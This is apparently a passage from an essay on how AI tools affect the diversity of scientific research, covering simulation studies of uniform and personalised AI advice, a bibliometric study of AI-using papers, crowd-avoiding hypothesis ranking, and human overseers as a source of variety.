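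Hallgren and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models need pluralists. This conclusion is partly built into their assumptions, since a monist has no opinion about rival theories to share. Their scientists also receive the same kind of evidence whatever they believe, so the community cannot lose a theory by ceasing to test it. In an additional experiment, opinions changed faster when everyone was linked. This doesn't contradict Zollman, because his trap depends on scientists choosing what to test. Hallgren and colleagues say they have not shown that pluralism improves discovery. Even so, it is sensible to suggest that an AI that summarises a field should report how strong the evidence is for each rival theory, as well as what the leading theory predicts.

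### A search with many linked decisions

A choice between two treatments is much simpler than most research. A project involves dozens of decisions, and a good choice for one laboratory may be a bad one for another that has made different choices elsewhere. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, study this with an NK landscape, a model that comes from evolutionary biology. (An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members all do research in the same way.)

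A research strategy in the model is a list of N yes-or-no decisions, d₁ to d_N. Each decision contributes between 0 and 1, depending on how it is made and on K other decisions. The value of the strategy is the average contribution,

f(d) = (1/N) · Σ φ_i(d_i and the K decisions linked to it),

rescaled so that the best possible strategy scores 1. When K is 0, a scientist can improve each decision separately. When K is large, she can get stuck. For example, suppose that a mouse study with program X is worth 0.9, a fish study with program Y is worth 0.8, and either mismatch is worth 0.4. A laboratory with fish and program Y does worse if it changes only the program or only the animal, so it stays at 0.8.

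In the main simulations, 100 scientists make 20 decisions, each linked to nine others. AI can advise on ten of the decisions, the "computational module", but not on the other ten, which might concern the design of a patient study. Each scientist has a specialisation of 5, 10 or 15 decisions that she can change without help. She starts with a random strategy and does one thing per round:

- With probability 10%, she looks at her best-performing neighbour and copies the neighbour's whole strategy if it is better than hers.
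- Otherwise she either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within her specialisation. How often she asks is the AI use rate, which ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%.

She keeps a change only if it improves her strategy, so a useless suggestion doesn't make her strategy worse, but it does use up a round. At a use rate of 50%, she spends 45% of her rounds instead of 90% exploring by herself.

The last parameter is modularity, ρ, which measures how separable the two halves of the problem, or modules, are. Each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, counting itself. If ρ is 0.7, seven of the ten belong to its own module on average. If ρ is 1, all ten do, so the modules are independent.

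### Uniform, randomised and personalised advice

The simplest AI advises everyone to use the ten computational decisions of whichever scientist is currently doing best. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared it with the same community without AI. Uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions differed between two scientists over the course of the search.

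Less variety sometimes helped. When ρ was 0.8 or more and communities used the AI lightly or moderately, they ended up with better strategies, because a good set of computational decisions worked for nearly everyone. When ρ was 0.7 or less, uniform advice, such as recommending program X even to the laboratory with fish, brought little or no benefit, and heavy use did harm.

The long-run effect of uniform advice also depended on the scientists' own abilities. Early gains were large whether scientists could change 5 or 15 decisions by themselves. In the long run, those who could change only 5 kept a small benefit, while those who could change 15 often ended up worse off than without AI. Capable communities lose more by agreeing too soon. Someone who evaluated the AI after the first tenth of the simulation would have recommended it to both groups.

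Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. A randomised AI shares the computational decisions of a scientist drawn at random from the top tenth. A personalised AI identifies which single computational decision each scientist should change, given her other choices.

| Advice | Modules nearly separate | Modules closely linked | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps with light to moderate use | Little or no help, harmful with heavy use | Falls by 25% on average over all settings |
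| Randomised | Helps, even with heavy use if ρ = 1 | Little or no help, harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| Personalised | Helps, but less when ρ = 1 | Helps substantially | Stays level or rises slightly with light use |

Recommending a random good scientist's decisions stops everyone from copying the same person, but those decisions suit a laboratory with fish no better than the best scientist's do. Personalised advice solves both problems. It does less well when the modules are independent, partly because it leads each scientist to the nearest good solution, where she stays. A version of the advice that can change two decisions at once does better.

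Personalised advice also brought much larger gains when people specialised in what the AI could not do. In these runs, about three quarters of the decisions a scientist could explore by herself lay outside the computational module. This supports dividing the work between people and AI, which here benefits a whole community and not just one team.

However, the comparison favours the personalised AI. The uniform AI has information only about which existing strategy scores highest, while the personalised one has access to the true value of changes that nobody has tried and compares ten of them in the round a scientist takes to try one. Some of its advantage must come from this extra information rather than from tailoring its advice. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an AI that copies all ten decisions from whichever colleague's choices would suit the user best. It clearly beat uniform advice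 too, but it also has access to the results of untried combinations. They still found the same pattern when the personalised AI sometimes gave random advice. No existing AI has access to the true value of an untested research plan, so the results for uniform advice are probably a better guide to the present than those for personalised advice.

For all three kinds of AI in the model, the community did best at some intermediate rate of use. Real scientists can't tell at once whether a suggestion has improved their work, though, and bad advice that wastes one round in the model can waste a year in a laboratory.

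### AI use and the breadth of published research

Publication records offer some evidence on whether AI is narrowing science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Measured against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, which reflects both missed papers and false alarms. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

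Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

They measured breadth by using another language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from its centre to its farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and this held in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many researchers gather around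 a popular result without building on one another's work. Hao and colleagues think that AI research moves towards subjects with plentiful data.

This fits Kitcher's worry, since individuals gain from a choice that may not suit the field. But the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science with AI against science without it. If AI made it easy to write 100 extra papers on a popular subject, and nobody gave up any other work, AI papers would look narrow even though the field still covered everything it had before. Science would contract only if AI drew people away from other subjects, and the difference in extent does not show that it did. Papers that use the same technique also tend to use the same words, which may place them closer together than their subjects are. The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance, so it does not mean that AI research covers 4.63% fewer topics.

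Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove causation and that they miss any use of AI not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. Most of their data also come from before generative AI, when "AI" meant dozens of different techniques that scientists adapted to their own problems. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when thousands of laboratories use the same few language models.

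### AI that avoids the crowd

James Evans, who co-wrote that study, had earlier helped build an AI for the opposite purpose. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) mapped which scientists had worked on which materials and properties. They then took random walks through the map, going from a property to a paper, then to one of its authors, then to another paper by that author. If walks from a property often reach a material, somebody is likely to connect the two soon.

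This made the system good at predicting what scientists would do next. Up to 38% of the COVID-19 treatments it proposed using literature from before 2020 entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for a method that used only the text of papers. Its predictions of materials with useful electrical properties were on average twice as precise as the text-based ones. Such an AI could make crowding worse, because the hypotheses it ranks highest are the ones scientists were about to reach anyway.

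Sourati and Evans could also turn the prediction around. They scored each hypothesis on its scientific plausibility and on how far it lay from the experts' reach, and combined the scores with a weight β between −1 and 1. A simple version of such a rule is

(1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance from the experts.

Suppose a familiar hypothesis has plausibility 0.8 and distance 0.1, and a neglected one has plausibility 0.7 and distance 0.9. The familiar one scores higher at β = 0 (0.8 to 0.7), but the neglected one scores higher at β = 0.25 (0.75 to 0.625). If β is too high, absurd ideas score highest because no scientist is near them.

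The best range was about 0.2 to 0.3. Scientists seldom published the hypotheses from this range in the following years, but for many properties these hypotheses scored higher on average than the discoveries scientists did publish. The scores came from physical calculations and protein networks rather than experiments, and were available for fewer than half of the properties.

After the *Nature* study, Evans's group at the University of Chicago returned to the idea in *The Thrill of Surprise*, which calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that help scientists observe and test new things as well as reason about existing data. Cang's experiment with the hidden peak suggests that current agents will not do this by default. A crowd-avoiding AI would also have to give different laboratories different answers. If it gave them all the same top hypothesis, they would all arrive at the same neglected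 spot.

### Many different AI systems

Singer and Garzino Demo propose diversity among the AI systems themselves. They object that developers, benchmarks and safety research all focus on making or managing one supremely capable model. They argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another. This is because such groups search more widely, keep unpopular hypotheses alive for longer, and can let some members be careful while others take risks, none of which requires the members to be human.

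Their case rests on models and historical examples of human groups, and some of the models are disputed. Weisberg and Muldoon argued in 2009 that "mavericks", who avoid approaches others have already tried, help a community make progress. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reply that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that errors in the earlier paper led to its conclusions about diversity. They also doubt that learning from others helps with very complex problems, which agrees with the results for uniform advice on closely linked decisions.

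Buying models from several companies may not produce much diversity. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite evidence that agents start out alike even when they run on different model families, and a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. A laboratory would need to check how often its systems propose the same ideas or make the same mistakes.

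### Overseers as a source of variety

Human oversight could supply some of the missing variety. Suppose the shared AI recommends the better approach to all six teams in the earlier example. Each team has an overseer who sometimes overrides the advice and chooses the weaker approach, independently of the others and without special insight.

| How often each overseer overrides the AI | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
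|---|---|
| Never | 78.8% |
| One time in six | 80.9% |
| One time in three | 80.6% |
| Half the time | 77.5% |

A moderate number of these overrides makes the field more likely to succeed, even though each one moves a team from the better approach to the weaker one. The benefit disappears when overseers override about 45% of the time. Measuring only each team's own results would make all of this oversight look harmful.

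The overseers must also be independent. If all six asked the same second AI whether to override, they would all make the same choice. If that AI told them to override one time in three, the field's chance of success would fall to 66%, well below its chance with no oversight.

Since these overseers choose at random, a randomised AI could do the same job at almost no cost. Paying people to do it is worthwhile only if they differ from the AI, and from each other, in useful ways. The scholars in the theory-building study varied more than the models did. In the photograph experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people differed from the classifiers but were about as similar to each other as the classifiers were to one another. Overseers with the same training may therefore add less variety than one would expect from their number, and overseers who base their opinions on the same AI's summaries may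 add hardly any.

Variety at the start may not last either. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that started from different human ideas could abandon them. Kitcher's example of useful stubbornness is Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the evidence seemed to be against it. Agents that follow the best score so far would have dropped the theory.

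Asaria and colleagues at the company Transformer Lab have tried to preserve variety in a "society" of some ten thousand AI agents acting as researchers. A human "mayor" controls the supply of computing time but assigns no tasks. The mayor sets up laboratories with different mandates and a mixture of roles, including mavericks, followers who extend promising work, and skeptics who try to refute it. The laboratories then compete for grants. One laboratory reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computing, but the laboratories that tested the underlying claim disagree. Nobody outside has reviewed the papers, and nobody has compared this system with simpler ways of organising the agents.

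The mayor had given the laboratories one broad aim and named no technique, but their work soon converged on growing a large model from a smaller trained one. The mayor then wrote each new call for proposals in response to their papers, so the calls narrowed too. Several mayors with separate budgets would be closer to the six independent overseers.
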